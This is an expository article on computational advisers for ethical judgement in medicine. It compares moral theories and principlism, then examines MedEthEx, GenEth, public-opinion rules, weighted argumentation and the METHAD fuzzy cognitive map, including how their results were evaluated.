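# Methods for algorithm-supported ethical judgement and how their assumptions differ

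## What an algorithm needs before it can support an ethical judgement

An ethical judgement is a verdict on what someone ought to do, or on whether an act is right, together with the reasons for it. In algorithm-supported ethical judgement, a computer program acts as an adviser to the person making the judgement. It gives them a verdict, a score, some reasons or some questions, and the person then decides. Researchers have worked on such advisers for about twenty years, using hand-written rules, statistical learning from people's past verdicts and, more recently, language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots). Much of the work concerns medicine.

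In an invented case of a common type, an intensive-care team has kept a 78-year-old man on dialysis and a respirator for three weeks. He cannot speak for himself and left no written instructions. His daughter wants all treatment continued, two nurses think it only prolongs his dying, and the senior physician is unsure. *Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?* (Benzinger, Ursin and colleagues, 2023) reviews 44 papers and notes that physicians face ethical difficulties fairly often, typically over a patient's impaired capacity to decide, disagreement with the family or care at the end of life. Many hospitals have an ethics service for such cases, though coverage varies between countries.

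If the team turns to a program, someone first has to describe the case in a form it can process, such as numbers for age and chance of survival or a paragraph of plain text. Whatever the description omits cannot affect the answer. The program also needs a source of moral authority, something that makes pain count against the treatment and survival count for it. This could be a philosophical principle, the verdicts of a panel of ethicists, a public survey or the physician's own earlier decisions. It also needs a conflict rule, which is whatever it uses to reach a verdict when moral considerations favour different choices, as a small chance of recovery and a good deal of suffering do here. Finally, it needs a form of answer. METHAD, a prototype medical adviser, returns a number from zero (against the treatment) to one (in favour). Another program might return a question, such as whether the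 man ever talked about being kept alive by machines.

### Moral theories as a source of authority

Consequentialism holds that whether an act is right depends only on its consequences. In the classic utilitarian version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* defines it, an act is right if and only if the total good it produces for everyone, minus the total bad, is greater than for any other act open to the agent. This version counts only pleasure as good and only pain as bad. For the man on dialysis, the team would have to estimate the days he has left, the pain in them, the effect on his daughter and the needs of the next patient waiting for the bed. The theory resolves conflicts between these considerations by adding them up and comparing the totals for each option. But many consequentialists also value things such as knowledge, friendship or freedom, and they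 must weight those values against each other before they can add them. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, also point out that a computer cannot apply the principle without information about how every option would affect everyone in the long run, and nobody knows how to get it.

Deontologists judge a choice by whether it conforms to a moral norm. In the most familiar forms of deontology, some choices stay forbidden however good their effects. In the standard example, five of a surgeon's patients will die unless they get new organs, and a sixth, who is healthy, could supply them all. Simple consequentialism requires the surgeon to kill the healthy patient, whereas deontologists forbid it. Deontologists also care whether switching off a respirator causes a death or allows one. On one view in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007),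 staff who disconnect a respirator they attached themselves are allowing a death, because they are removing a defence that they had provided. This holds only if another patient could justifiably have had the machine. A program that followed this view would need information about who attached the respirator, which a utilitarian program could usually do without.

Virtue ethics centres on character. Suppose someone plainly needs help. A utilitarian would help because it makes people better off, a deontologist because a moral rule such as "treat others as you want them to treat you" requires it, and a virtue ethicist because it is the kind thing to do. The theory also relies on practical wisdom, which includes the ability to see that some features of a situation matter more than others and usually comes only with experience of life. A programmer would need a detailed specification of what this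 knowledge involves, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) concedes that the literature does not yet contain one.

Medical ethics mostly works with something less ambitious than a full theory. Beauchamp and Childress, in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, a textbook that first appeared in 1979, set out the approach that its critics named principlism. It weighs four principles:

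- beneficence, the duty to do the patient good
- non-maleficence, the duty not to harm
- respect for autonomy, which protects the patient's own informed choices
- justice, which concerns the fair distribution of care

Each principle is prima facie binding, meaning it holds unless a weightier consideration overrides it, and none outranks the others in advance. Beauchamp leaned towards consequentialism and Childress towards deontology when they began lecturing together in the 1970s, but they found they could both accept the same principles. The designers of an adviser built on these principles likewise need not first settle which moral theory is true.

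Principles are difficult to apply when they conflict, because the same principles can carry different weights in different cases. McCormick's *Principles of Bioethics* describes an adult Jehovah's Witness who understands that refusing a blood transfusion will probably be fatal and refuses it anyway. The physician gives priority to autonomy and respects the refusal. When the parents of a ten-year-old refuse the same transfusion, a judge in Washington State can overrule them, giving priority to preventing the child's death.

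Beauchamp and Childress handle such conflicts by specification and balancing. *Methods and principles in biomedical ethics* (Beauchamp, 2003) defines specification as making a general norm definite enough to guide action while keeping its original moral commitment. For example, "respect autonomy" might become "follow an informed adult's refusal of treatment, even a fatal one". Balancing sets the relative weight of the principles in a particular case. The philosopher Bernard Gert objected that there is no agreed method for setting these weights. *Principlism's Balancing Act* (2020) argues that both procedures depend on a view of what is good and bad for people, and that principlism lacks one.

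If a program's principles can override one another and it has no way to resolve the conflicts, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg observe, it will never reach a conclusion about what to do overall. Members of a hospital committee can resolve such conflicts by talking, but for a program, somebody has to write a rule for resolving them or supply data from which the program can learn one.

### Advising and deciding

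Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's example of someone who needs advice is a kidney transplant surgeon who was woken at 3 a.m. and had a few minutes to choose which patient would receive a deceased donor's kidney. He was groggy, had no time to read the charts and presumably liked some of his patients more than others. They propose a program that would learn from the surgeon's judgements in hundreds of conflicts and predict what he would say if he were free of ignorance, confusion and bias. The surgeon would still have to decide, but he could be more confident if the prediction matched his first thought. If it did not, he would have a reason to stop and think, and to call the ethics committee if there was time.

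An algorithm that advises a person has an easier job than a machine that acts alone, because it can report that a case is too close to call or ask for a missing fact. *Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025) surveys a field that is mainly about building ethics into a machine's own decisions. A machine in the middle of a task has to do something, even if that is only to stop.

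A program meant only to advise may in practice end up deciding. Its advice is most useful to a surgeon who has a few minutes and no charts, but that surgeon is also least able to check it. The review by Benzinger and colleagues found other worries. Some writers fear that a program's disagreement would undermine the confidence of relatives who must decide for a patient, and others fear that clinicians who rely on it would develop less ethical sensitivity of their own. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg think the danger to people's moral skills is overblown. Neither side could draw on experience with patients, because four of the five tools in the review were only proposals and developers had tried the fifth only on hypothetical cases.

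### Describing and recommending

A descriptive model represents how people do judge, whereas a recommendation concerns how they ought to. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), which presents Delphi, a system that learned from a large collection of people's moral judgements, illustrates the difference with two sentences. "People think abandoning babies is bad" states a fact about opinion, while "abandoning babies is bad" tells people how to behave. The paper classes Delphi as descriptive. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) replies that a model which generates moral judgements cannot avoid creating and reinforcing norms. This seems right at least for systems that give advice, because someone who enters a case and reads that the act is wrong has received a recommendation, whatever the system's designers intended.

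Developers often move from describing moral judgements to having their models make them. *Values, Ethics, Morals?* (Vida, Simon and Lauscher, 2023) surveyed 92 papers on morality in language technology, nine of which presented "ethical advisors". It lists eleven works whose developers claimed a basis in descriptive or applied ethics and then used their models to judge new situations. Of the 92 papers, 59 drew on moral psychology, which studies how people judge, and only 26 mentioned concepts from moral philosophy.

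The trouble with the slide is logical. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019) gives a deliberately bad argument: few people are honest, therefore dishonesty is ethical. The conclusion contains an ethical term that the premise does not supply. Similarly, if a program correctly predicts that 94 of 100 intensive-care physicians would withdraw treatment from the man on dialysis, that is a fact about physicians. To conclude that it should withdraw treatment, the team needs a further premise, perhaps that it ought to do what most such physicians would do. That premise is a moral claim and needs a defence. More data will not provide one, as *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues, because the data record what people chose, not whether they ought to have chosen it.

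Kim and colleagues reject the premise that machines ought to reflect observed human preferences and values, because those can be unethical. Most people cheat a little, and whole societies have condoned slavery. Designers can remove the bad examples, but then the ethics comes from whoever decides what to remove. One research group built a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. What it learned depended on which pedestrians it watched, and Kim and colleagues remark that it might have learned to jostle on a crowded New York street.

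Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg take a more careful approach, in which they would correct the predictions for ignorance, confusion and bias, then treat the result as evidence of what is right, without claiming that it makes anything right. This still requires the moral premise that informed, rational and impartial people tend to judge well. The premise is modest and many people would grant it, but it is hard to check. Kim and colleagues raise this problem about ethicists, because nobody can measure how often experts are right without first knowing the right answers from some other source.

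How often a program that predicts people's ethical judgements is right depends partly on how often those people are right. Suppose a question has two possible answers, people answer correctly in 80% of cases, and a program gives the same answer as people in 90% of cases. Suppose also that the program is equally likely to differ from people whether they are right or wrong. The program is right when it matches a correct judgement or departs from a mistaken one, which happens in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of cases. Even if it predicted people's answers perfectly, it would be right in only 80% of cases. Researchers can measure the 90% by comparing the program's answers with people's, but that comparison doesn't show how often people are right.

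### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid methods

Following Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's 2009 book *Moral Machines*, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg divide the ways of putting morality into a computer into three:

- Top-down: programmers write in general principles and the facts of a case, and the program infers a verdict.
- Bottom-up: the program learns from many cases that people have judged, and nobody tells it which features matter.
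- Hybrid: people name the features that matter, and the program learns from their verdicts how those features combine.

The designer of a top-down algorithm has to choose its moral principles, and moral theorists disagree about them. Bottom-up learning avoids that choice but needs an enormous amount of data, because a program without a list of relevant features must consider even whether a sentence says "a" or "the". It may also predict verdicts well without giving anything a patient would recognise as a reason. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg prefer a hybrid method because of these problems, though they admit that "supervised bottom-up" might be a more accurate name for theirs. Zhong and colleagues also warn that people draw the boundary between bottom-up and hybrid methods differently.

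The labels also leave out a good deal, such as whose verdicts a program learns from. Two hybrid programs could use the same features and learning procedure but recommend different patients for the same kidney because one learned from transplant surgeons' verdicts and the other from the public's.

### Five questions for any method

1. Which features does it admit? Leaving a feature out is already a moral choice. Kim and colleagues make this point about the Moral Machine, a website that asked millions of people whom a driverless car should spare. Its scenarios did not mention race. The answers therefore give an incomplete picture of people's prejudices, and nobody has evaluated the preferences that remain.
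2. Whose judgement does it trust? Ethicists, clinicians, the public and the user are all candidates, and they differ. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg note that expert committees often hold different values from the community around them, which pays for its public hospitals and so has some claim to see its values represented.
3. How does it settle conflicts? A method may rank its considerations, add them up with fixed weights, learn the weights from cases or hand the conflict back to the user.
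4. What does it output? A score of 0.6 and a list of reasons can come from the same case and leave a clinician with quite different things to do next.
5. What would it count as a mistake? For a descriptive model, a mistake is a wrong prediction, so if the physicians it learned from all err in the same way, agreeing with them counts as a success. For a top-down program, a mistake is a verdict that does not follow from its principles, and a badly chosen principle will not show up as an error at all.

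Human ethics services do not provide a ready standard for the fifth question either, because researchers still disagree about which outcomes show that an ethics consultation went well. Benzinger and colleagues nevertheless treat these services as the gold standard for support in the clinic.

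## MedEthEx and GenEth: rules learned from cases on which ethicists agree

Principlism lists what clinicians should weigh but contains no rule for weighing it. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes MedEthEx, a prototype adviser meant to supply such a rule for a single dilemma, in which a competent adult refuses a treatment that a health worker has recommended. The worker can accept the refusal as final or try again to change the patient's mind, but cannot force the treatment.

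The team, which included a philosopher, had already written Jeremy, a program based on a version of utilitarianism. Jeremy asked the user to rate how pleasant or unpleasant each option would be for each person, from −2 to 2. It multiplied each rating by a likelihood of 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2 and recommended the option with the highest total. But most ethicists think utilitarianism permits too much, as in the case of the surgeon with five dying patients. The team preferred the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of prima facie duties. Ross left conflicts between duties to intuition, and Anderson and colleagues thought this would let people justify whatever they already wanted to do.

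### Scoring the options

The duties of non-maleficence, beneficence and respect for autonomy bear on the refusal dilemma. Each option gets a whole-number score on each duty. For non-maleficence, −2 means the option will probably lead to severe harm that staff could have prevented, and +2 means it will probably prevent severe harm. Beneficence scores have the same range but concern the patient's quality of life. For autonomy, trying again scores −1, accepting a refusal that is not fully autonomous scores +1, and accepting a fully autonomous one scores +2. A fully autonomous refusal requires an adequate understanding of the situation and freedom from both outside pressure, such as a lack of money, and internal constraints, such as pain or irrational fear.

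In one of the paper's cases, a patient will probably die of an infection without an antibiotic but refuses it because of a long-standing religious belief. Trying again to change the patient's mind scores +2 on non-maleficence, +2 on beneficence and −1 on autonomy, while accepting the refusal scores −2, −2 and +2. The ethicists judge that accepting is right. The program subtracts the scores for trying again from those for accepting, which gives −4, −4 and +3. Negative differences favour trying again, and positive ones favour accepting.

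Anderson and colleagues trained MedEthEx on this case and three others. Each difference below is the right option's score minus the other option's, listed in the order non-maleficence, beneficence, autonomy.

| Treatment | Reason for refusing | Right option | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic for a life-threatening infection | Long-standing religious belief | Accept | −4, −4, +3 |
| Medicine for some symptoms of a virus | False rumours that it is unsafe | Accept | 0, −2, +2 |
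| Chemotherapy that would add a few months of life | Belief, against clear evidence, that he has no cancer | Try again | +2, +2, −2 |
| Safe surgery to remove a large facial growth | Resignation, which the doctor puts down to depression | Try again | 0, +4, −2 |

### Learning the rule

Inductive logic programming is a form of machine learning that searches for a logical rule covering all the positive examples, in which a relation holds, and none of the negative examples, in which it does not. In MedEthEx the relation is "this option is ethically preferable to that one". The four verdicts are the positive examples, and swapping the two options in each case gives four negative ones.

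Each clause of the rule sets a minimum for each of the three differences, and an option is preferable if it meets all the minimums in at least one clause. The algorithm starts with minimums so low that every example passes, then raises them until no negative example passes. If this also excludes a positive example, the algorithm adds another clause to cover it. The resulting rule is no more restrictive than the examples require, though it may not be the shortest such rule.

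MedEthEx learned that staff should try again to change the patient's mind if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some harm or deprive the patient of a large improvement in quality of life. Otherwise, they should accept the refusal. The clause that settles the antibiotic case requires a difference of at least 3 on autonomy and sets no requirement for the other duties. Only accepting a fully autonomous refusal reaches 3, so staff must respect every such refusal, even a fatal one. The dilemma allows 18 combinations of scores, and the rule covers all of them, though it was learned from only four.

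Anderson and colleagues rejected the simpler method of giving each duty a fixed weight and adding up the weighted scores. That method cannot fit their own cases on the scale they used. If *n*, *b* and *a* are positive weights for non-maleficence, beneficence and autonomy, the antibiotic case requires 3*a* > 4*n* + 4*b*. The chemotherapy case requires 2*n* + 2*b* > 2*a*, so 4*n* + 4*b* > 4*a*. Together these require 3*a* > 4*a*, which is impossible when *a* is positive. But if accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored 6 instead of 2, weights of *n* = 1.1, *b* = 0.6 and *a* = 1 would reproduce the learned rule's answers in all 18 cases.

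### GenEth and its test

*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) extended the method to other dilemmas. It begins with no duties, whereas MedEthEx began with duties that its designers had chosen. An ethicist enters a case, names its relevant features, states how strongly each is present and says which option is right. The program then adds a duty to maximise each feature present in the right option and a duty to minimise each feature absent from it.

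GenEth also detects contradictions. If two cases have the same scores but opposite verdicts, and both verdicts are correct, the ethicist must have missed a feature or used too coarse a scale. For example, a car that can take control from its driver should do so if the driver is speeding for no apparent reason, but not if the driver is rushing a passenger to hospital. The ethicist therefore needs a feature for preventing harm to people as well as one for keeping to the speed limit.

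Anderson and Anderson intended these rules mainly for machines that act alone, but they included the refusal of treatment in their test. They asked five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions about such refusals, medication reminders, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists' answers matched GenEth's 123 times out of 140 (88%), and a majority agreed with it on every question.

That figure probably overstates how well the rules extend to new cases, because 60% of the questions came from the training cases. The five judges also included the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program every time. The other four agreed with it in 95 of 112 answers (85%), with individual rates from 75% to 89%.

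The ethicists disagreed with GenEth most often about refusals of treatment. Anderson and Anderson find this somewhat reassuring, since they think autonomous machines are less likely to work in such a sensitive area. It is less reassuring for a system that advises clinicians, because they would ask it this sort of question. Anderson and Anderson also expect agreement to rise if they reword the questions to make the ethical features clearer. It might, but the ethicists would then have less to work out for themselves, since much of the skill in judging a messy case is seeing which features matter.

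### Assumptions behind the learned rules

The method relies on ethicists being right when they agree. For MedEthEx, Anderson and colleagues took a book by Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and the views of their team's own ethicist to reflect a general consensus. Anderson and Anderson would not let machines decide where ethicists disagree, but the algorithm cannot correct a mistaken consensus. Consensus also changes over time. Anderson and colleagues mention medicine's recent move away from paternalism, and a program trained on an earlier generation's verdicts might have learned to press patients much harder.

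Staff must also be able to turn a patient's situation into whole numbers. The design for MedEthEx includes questions to guide them, but staff make much of the ethical judgement when they answer those questions. In the facial growth case, the recommendation depends on whether the man's resignation comes from depression or from a settled acceptance of how he looks. If the doctor concludes that he has accepted it with a clear mind, the refusal counts as fully autonomous and the recommendation changes to "accept".

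The method assumes that a rule learned from clear cases will hold for others until someone finds a counterexample. Anderson and colleagues planned to try MedEthEx's rule on other dilemmas involving the same three duties, where it could give contradictory results. Suppose two options are equal on beneficence and autonomy, but one is a point better on non-maleficence. Under the published clauses, each option is preferable to the other, even though one does less harm. This cannot happen in the refusal dilemma, because the options there always differ on autonomy.

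### Graded cases and readable rules

Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*, argue that logical rules suit medical ethics poorly because they treat statements as either true or false, whereas clinical discussions need finer distinctions. (They write "integer logic programming" where they mean inductive logic programming.) Suppose a patient refuses life-saving surgery partly from conviction and partly from fear. Staff have to classify the refusal as fully autonomous or not, and the recommendation depends on which they choose. The recommendation doesn't show that the case was borderline. For their own adviser, METHAD, Meier and colleagues chose a fuzzy cognitive map, a small network of weighted links that can represent degrees.

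They also expect rules that cover many interacting factors to become long and convoluted. The published rules partly support this. MedEthEx needed four clauses for its four training cases, and GenEth needed five for six driving cases. MedEthEx also didn't address the most controversial questions in medicine. Meier and colleagues note that the law already gives patients who can decide for themselves the right to refuse treatment.

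Anderson and Anderson defend logical rules because people can read them. A clinician can find the clause that produced a recommendation and the case from which that clause was learned. Someone who thinks a slight harm never justifies pressing a patient again could look up the chemotherapy case and dispute its verdict. If the ethicists changed their minds, the program would learn a different rule. Inductive logic programming also works with very few examples, which helps because agreed verdicts are scarce.

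This is an advantage over a system that gives only a number. It helps less with the patient who is both convinced and afraid, because the difficulty there is choosing the score, and a clear rule cannot make that easier. Zhong and colleagues similarly find logic-based methods transparent but inflexible, since people have to encode all the relevant information by hand.

### Adding public opinion and weights

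In *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion*, Awad, Anderson and colleagues (2020) propose a method for policy questions on which experts cannot agree. Experts choose the relevant features, members of the public judge short scenarios built from those features, and inductive logic programming turns the majority's judgements into a rule. They tried this on 16 dilemmas from the Moral Machine, a website about driverless cars, using about 15,500 responses from some 1,200 people.

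In all 16 dilemmas, the majority chose to spare people crossing the road legally over people crossing illegally, so a single condition about legality would have fitted every verdict. Yet the rule the program learned includes conditions about the numbers of women, men and children spared. Because the rule is readable, anyone can see those conditions and object to them.

Awad and colleagues want to use public opinion as a tie-breaker, with experts overseeing the process to keep a majority from imposing its interests on a minority. They concede that the experts' choice of features may be biased. Most of their respondents were college-educated men in their twenties and thirties, and they recommend using a nationally representative sample instead.

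*Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues, 2025) returns to the refusal of medication. In assumption-based argumentation, an argument combines an assumption, here an ethical principle, with the facts of a case to reach a conclusion. One argument attacks another if its conclusion contradicts the other's assumption. Baldi and colleagues attach weights to the facts but deliberately not to the principles. The user can also set a budget, the weight of conflict they will tolerate.

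In Baldi and colleagues' example, a care robot offers medication to a seriously ill patient with reduced mental capacity, who refuses it. The risk of harm has a weight of 7 and the refusal a weight of 9. Beneficence and the risk support giving the medication, while autonomy and the refusal support withholding it. The program presents these as two consistent positions, and it can also keep both principles if the user tolerates a conflict of weight 7. Since withholding has a weight of 9 and giving a weight of 7, Baldi and colleagues read the result as a slight recommendation to respect the refusal, though a human operator can override the recommendation.

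Comparing 9 with 7 assumes that a point of reluctance counts as much as a point of risk, so the comparison still weights autonomy against beneficence. The example also treats the patient's reduced capacity as raising the risk, but not as weakening the refusal. If the patient still counted as competent, MedEthEx's rule would favour trying again to persuade them, because the refusal would not be fully autonomous and accepting it could lead to severe harm.

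## METHAD: medical principles weighed by a trained network

The weights determine the outcome in Baldi and colleagues' example, so their source matters. Meier and colleagues had a program learn its weights from cases that ethicists had already judged. Their adviser, METHAD (short for Medical Ethics Advisor), is a prototype from the Technical University of Munich, published in March 2022. A doctor or nurse answers twenty questions about a patient and a proposed treatment, and METHAD returns a number from 0 (strongly against the treatment) to 1 (strongly in favour). Unlike MedEthEx, it also covers children, patients who can no longer decide, futile treatment and the withdrawal of treatment.

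The team chose principlism because its principles apply to every type of case and convert fairly easily into numbers. They seem to have been less sure about the technique. The university's Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence paid for the work, and its project page, *METHAD*, describes a plan to try several kinds of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. But the published system uses a fuzzy cognitive map. Omari and Mohammadian (2016), in *Rule based fuzzy cognitive maps and natural language processing in machine ethics*, had already suggested such maps for conflicts between duties because they suit subjects like ethics, where data are scarce and uncertain. A deep neural network would have needed far more cases than the team could collect. Its internal units also usually have no meaning that a person can read, whereas people named every node in METHAD's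 map.

### Turning the principles into questions

Meier and colleagues took their questions from issues that clinical ethics committees usually discuss in a case. They limited the form to twenty questions because a longer one would use up the time the program should save, while a much shorter one would produce advice too general to help. Staff can fill in the form alone or with the patient. The first questions cover the patient's present health and what would probably happen without the treatment, since patients differ in how much they value an extra month of life.

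For beneficence, the user enters how much the treatment is expected to lengthen the patient's life and improve its quality, and how likely each gain is. Quality is harder to express as a number than length, so METHAD accepts the total score from whichever standard questionnaire suits the illness. It matters who answers the questionnaire, because people without a disability often underestimate how good life is for people who have one. Some treatments also improve length at the expense of quality, or the reverse. Dialysis, for example, prolongs life but makes it less pleasant. A slider therefore records whether the patient cares more about length or quality of life.

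Non-maleficence uses the same two scales for losses. The user enters how far the treatment might shorten the patient's life or lower its quality, how likely this is, and how willing the patient is to take the risk.

To assess autonomy, METHAD rates the patient's capacity to make decisions, meaning the ability to communicate a choice, understand the relevant information, appreciate the medical consequences and reason about the options. Doctors usually record this capacity as yes or no, but METHAD uses four levels (not, marginally, moderately and fully capable) because patients without full capacity can often still express a preference. It also records whether the patient has reached the age of majority.

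If the patient's capacity is impaired, the form uses other evidence of the patient's wishes. The best evidence is a valid advance directive, in which a competent adult sets out wishes for later treatment. Many directives are vague or do not cover the situation that arises, so the user rates how well the instructions fit the decision. Without a usable directive, a surrogate (usually the next of kin) must decide as the patient would have, and the user rates how well the surrogate knows the patient's wishes. If nobody knows them, only beneficence and non-maleficence should count.

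For the 78-year-old man on dialysis, staff would enter that he lacks capacity and has no advance directive. They would then have to rate how well his daughter knows what he would have wanted, not how strongly she wants treatment to continue.

Meier and colleagues expected the network to learn this order of precedence from its cases, for instance that a directive that fits well should count for more than one that fits badly. They do not describe the order as a set of fixed rules.

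### From the answers to a score

The map has 21 nodes and 54 links. Some nodes stand for facts about the case, others for principles, and one for the recommendation. Since the principles and the recommendation take up some of the nodes, the twenty answers cannot each have their own. A positive link means that more of one thing leads to more of another, as capacity does for autonomy. A negative link means that more of one thing leads to less of another, as a loss of quality of life does for non-maleficence. The team's ethicists advised on which concepts to include and which to connect.

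Every node holds a value between 0 and 1. To update a node, the program multiplies the value of each node that feeds into it by the weight of the link between them, adds up the results and puts the total through an S-shaped function:

new value = *f*(*w*₁*A*₁ + *w*₂*A*₂ + …), where *f*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

Here the *A*s are the values of the nodes that feed in and the *w*s are the weights. A total of 0 gives 0.5, large positive totals give values near 1, and large negative totals give values near 0.

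An invented map with two inputs and one output illustrates the calculation, though its weights are not METHAD's. Suppose a treatment has a medical benefit of 0.9, with a weight of 2, and a competent patient refuses it, which counts as 1, with a weight of −1. The total is 0.9 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 0.8, and *f*(0.8) is about 0.69. METHAD treats an output of 0.5 or more as a recommendation to treat, so the advice is to treat. If the weight of the refusal is −3 instead, the total is 1.8 − 3 = −1.2 and the output is about 0.23, which means "do not treat". Only the weight of the refusal differs between the two calculations, and the advice changes to "do not treat" once that weight falls below −1.8.

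The same map can represent the patient from the last section who refuses life-saving surgery partly from conviction and partly from fear. If staff enter the refusal as 0.5 and its weight is −3, the total is 0.3 and the output is 0.57. If they entered it as 0.6, the output would be exactly 0.5. A clinician can tell from an output so close to 0.5 that the case is borderline, which MedEthEx's rule could not show.

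The usual definition of a fuzzy cognitive map differs from the toy in two ways. *Interpretable Synthetic Medical Tabular Data Generation for Clinical Decision Support* (2026) limits weights to between −1 and 1 and adds each node's previous value to its total. The limit does not affect the toy's answers, because dividing its weights by 3 and making the S-curve three times steeper gives identical results. Adding the previous value does not change the advice either, since the two versions of the toy then settle at about 0.84 and 0.29.

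A map like METHAD's needs several rounds of updating because the answers first affect the principles, which then affect the recommendation. The program repeats the update until the values stop changing.

The network needs intermediate nodes so that the effect of one input can depend on another. A refusal ought to matter more if the patient has capacity, but a plain sum gives it the same effect either way. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that refusal feeds into an intermediate node with a weight of 4 and incapacity with a weight of −8. If the patient has capacity, the refusal raises the node from 0.5 to 0.98. If the patient lacks capacity, the refusal raises it only from almost 0 to 0.02, because the S-curve is nearly flat there. A network can therefore learn to give some refusals almost no effect, provided that its training cases show which ones.

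### Finding the weights

In early fuzzy cognitive maps, experts described the strength, or weight, of each link in words, and fuzzy logic converted the words into numbers. *Automatic Generation of Individual Fuzzy Cognitive Maps from Longitudinal Data* (2022) credits Stach and colleagues with being the first to set all the weights from data, in 2005, using a genetic algorithm. METHAD's designers also used a genetic algorithm, which is a search method based on biological evolution.

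The search begins with a pool of complete sets of weights, chosen at random. The program runs every training case through every set and compares the outputs with the labels, which are human verdicts on the cases. If the label for the invented refusal is 0, the weights 2 and −1 are off by 0.69, and 2 and −3 are off by 0.23. The second set is fitter, so it has a better chance of becoming a parent. The program makes new sets by mixing the weights of two parents, and it occasionally changes a weight at random to try values that neither parent had. In the 2005 version, the pool holds 100 sets and the search ends after at most 100,000 generations. METHAD's search ends when performance reaches a chosen level or has stopped improving for some time.

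A genetic algorithm needs only a way to score the weights, not a formula for improving them. But each run can produce different weights, and none are guaranteed to be the best.

Meier and colleagues value the result because people can inspect it. An ethicist can check whether the sign and size of any weight are reasonable, and would notice, for example, if capacity lowered respect for a patient's wishes. This is an advantage over a deep network, but a limited one, because the map has 54 links and each round of testing trained it on only 46 published cases and their altered copies. With so few cases, quite different sets of weights may fit about equally well, in which case any single weight is weak evidence of how ethicists weigh anything.

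The team also publishes graphs of the output as it changes during a calculation. In the graph for a competent refusal, the output rises sharply and then falls. This shows how values spread through the links and is not a record of deliberation, although Meier and colleagues describe it as METHAD calculating the enormous medical benefit and then taking the refusal into account. *Automatic Generation of Individual Fuzzy Cognitive Maps from Longitudinal Data* explains that a genetic algorithm of the 2005 type scores only the final result, and METHAD's training likewise rewarded recommendations that came close to the labels.

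Byrnes and Robinson (2025), in *Transparency and Authority Concerns with Using AI to Make Ethical Recommendations*, object that programs of this kind would in effect be black boxes, leaving staff unable to explain and justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. This is too strong for METHAD's map, which anyone can read, but fairer when applied to what a clinician could do with the output. Telling the daughter that the beneficence node reached 0.8 would not give her a reason. Meier (2026), in *Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas*, accepts that METHAD offers no argument in words and thinks an ideal adviser would supply one along with the number.

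### The cases and the test

Supervised learning needs a definite answer for every case, and in ethics it is hard to say who should provide it. Meier and colleagues considered three sources. They rejected court judgments because courts weigh matters that have no place in medical ethics, and public surveys because a survey cannot convey the detail of a clinical case. They settled on the kind of case that goes before clinical ethics committees. To avoid reproducing the habits of their own hospital, they took 69 cases from seven published collections.

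For each case, they entered values for the twenty questions and a label. Many of the books suggested a preferred solution. Where a book did not, the ethics team at the Munich institute supplied the label by predicting what a committee would most likely decide. Meier and colleagues acknowledge that committees' decisions are not objectively correct. They aimed to replicate as closely as possible what ethics committees typically recommend. METHAD is therefore a descriptive model, although staff would read its output as advice.

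The team enlarged the data with copies of the cases, each with a single value changed, so that the program could learn which factors made a difference. This is a sensible use of scarce data, but someone still has to decide the right answer for each altered case. The copies therefore add the judgement of the people who made them, but no new experience from hospitals.

Meier and colleagues tested METHAD by three-fold cross-validation. Three times, they shuffled the cases and used two thirds for training and one third for testing, keeping the mix of case types the same. Because the genetic algorithm involves chance, they trained ten models on each split and averaged the results. In training, the output differed from the label by 0.11 on average, and METHAD agreed with the ethicists in 92% of cases. In testing, the average difference was 0.23, and METHAD agreed with the ethicists in 75% of cases.

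| Type of case | Cases | Agreement in training | Agreement in testing | Average error in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning of life, pregnancy and abortion | 8 | 82% | 68% | 0.25 |
| Consent in minors | 11 | 94% | 81% | 0.22 |
| Advance directives and consent in adults | 13 | 97% | 75% | 0.23 |
| Refusal of treatment | 11 | 100% | 92% | 0.18 |
| Request for or provision of futile treatment | 9 | 87% | 60% | 0.32 |
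| Withholding or withdrawing treatment | 14 | 95% | 83% | 0.17 |
| Mental health | 3 | 68% | 27% | 0.30 |
| All cases | 69 | 92% | 75% | 0.23 |

METHAD's output can be close to the ethicists' label and still count as a disagreement, as when the label is 0.6 and the output 0.45. It can also count as agreement when the error is large. If the label is 1.0 and the output 0.55, the two agree, although the ethicists were certain and the output barely favoured treatment. Coin and Dubljević, whose own model is the subject of the next section, think the lack of a neutral midpoint biases the system towards treatment.

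The 75% is hard to interpret because the article does not compare METHAD with any simple baseline, such as a program that ignores the case and always gives the more common verdict. If 70% of the labels favoured treatment, that program would score 70%, and the map would have added little. If the labels were evenly divided, it would score 50%, and METHAD would look much better. The article does not report how many labels favoured treatment. Even a fair comparison would be rough, since a score of 75% on 69 cases has a margin of error of about ten percentage points each way.

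It is also unclear whether the altered copies of a test case stayed out of the training data. If any were in it, METHAD was tested on cases nearly identical to ones it was trained on, and the test figures are too high.

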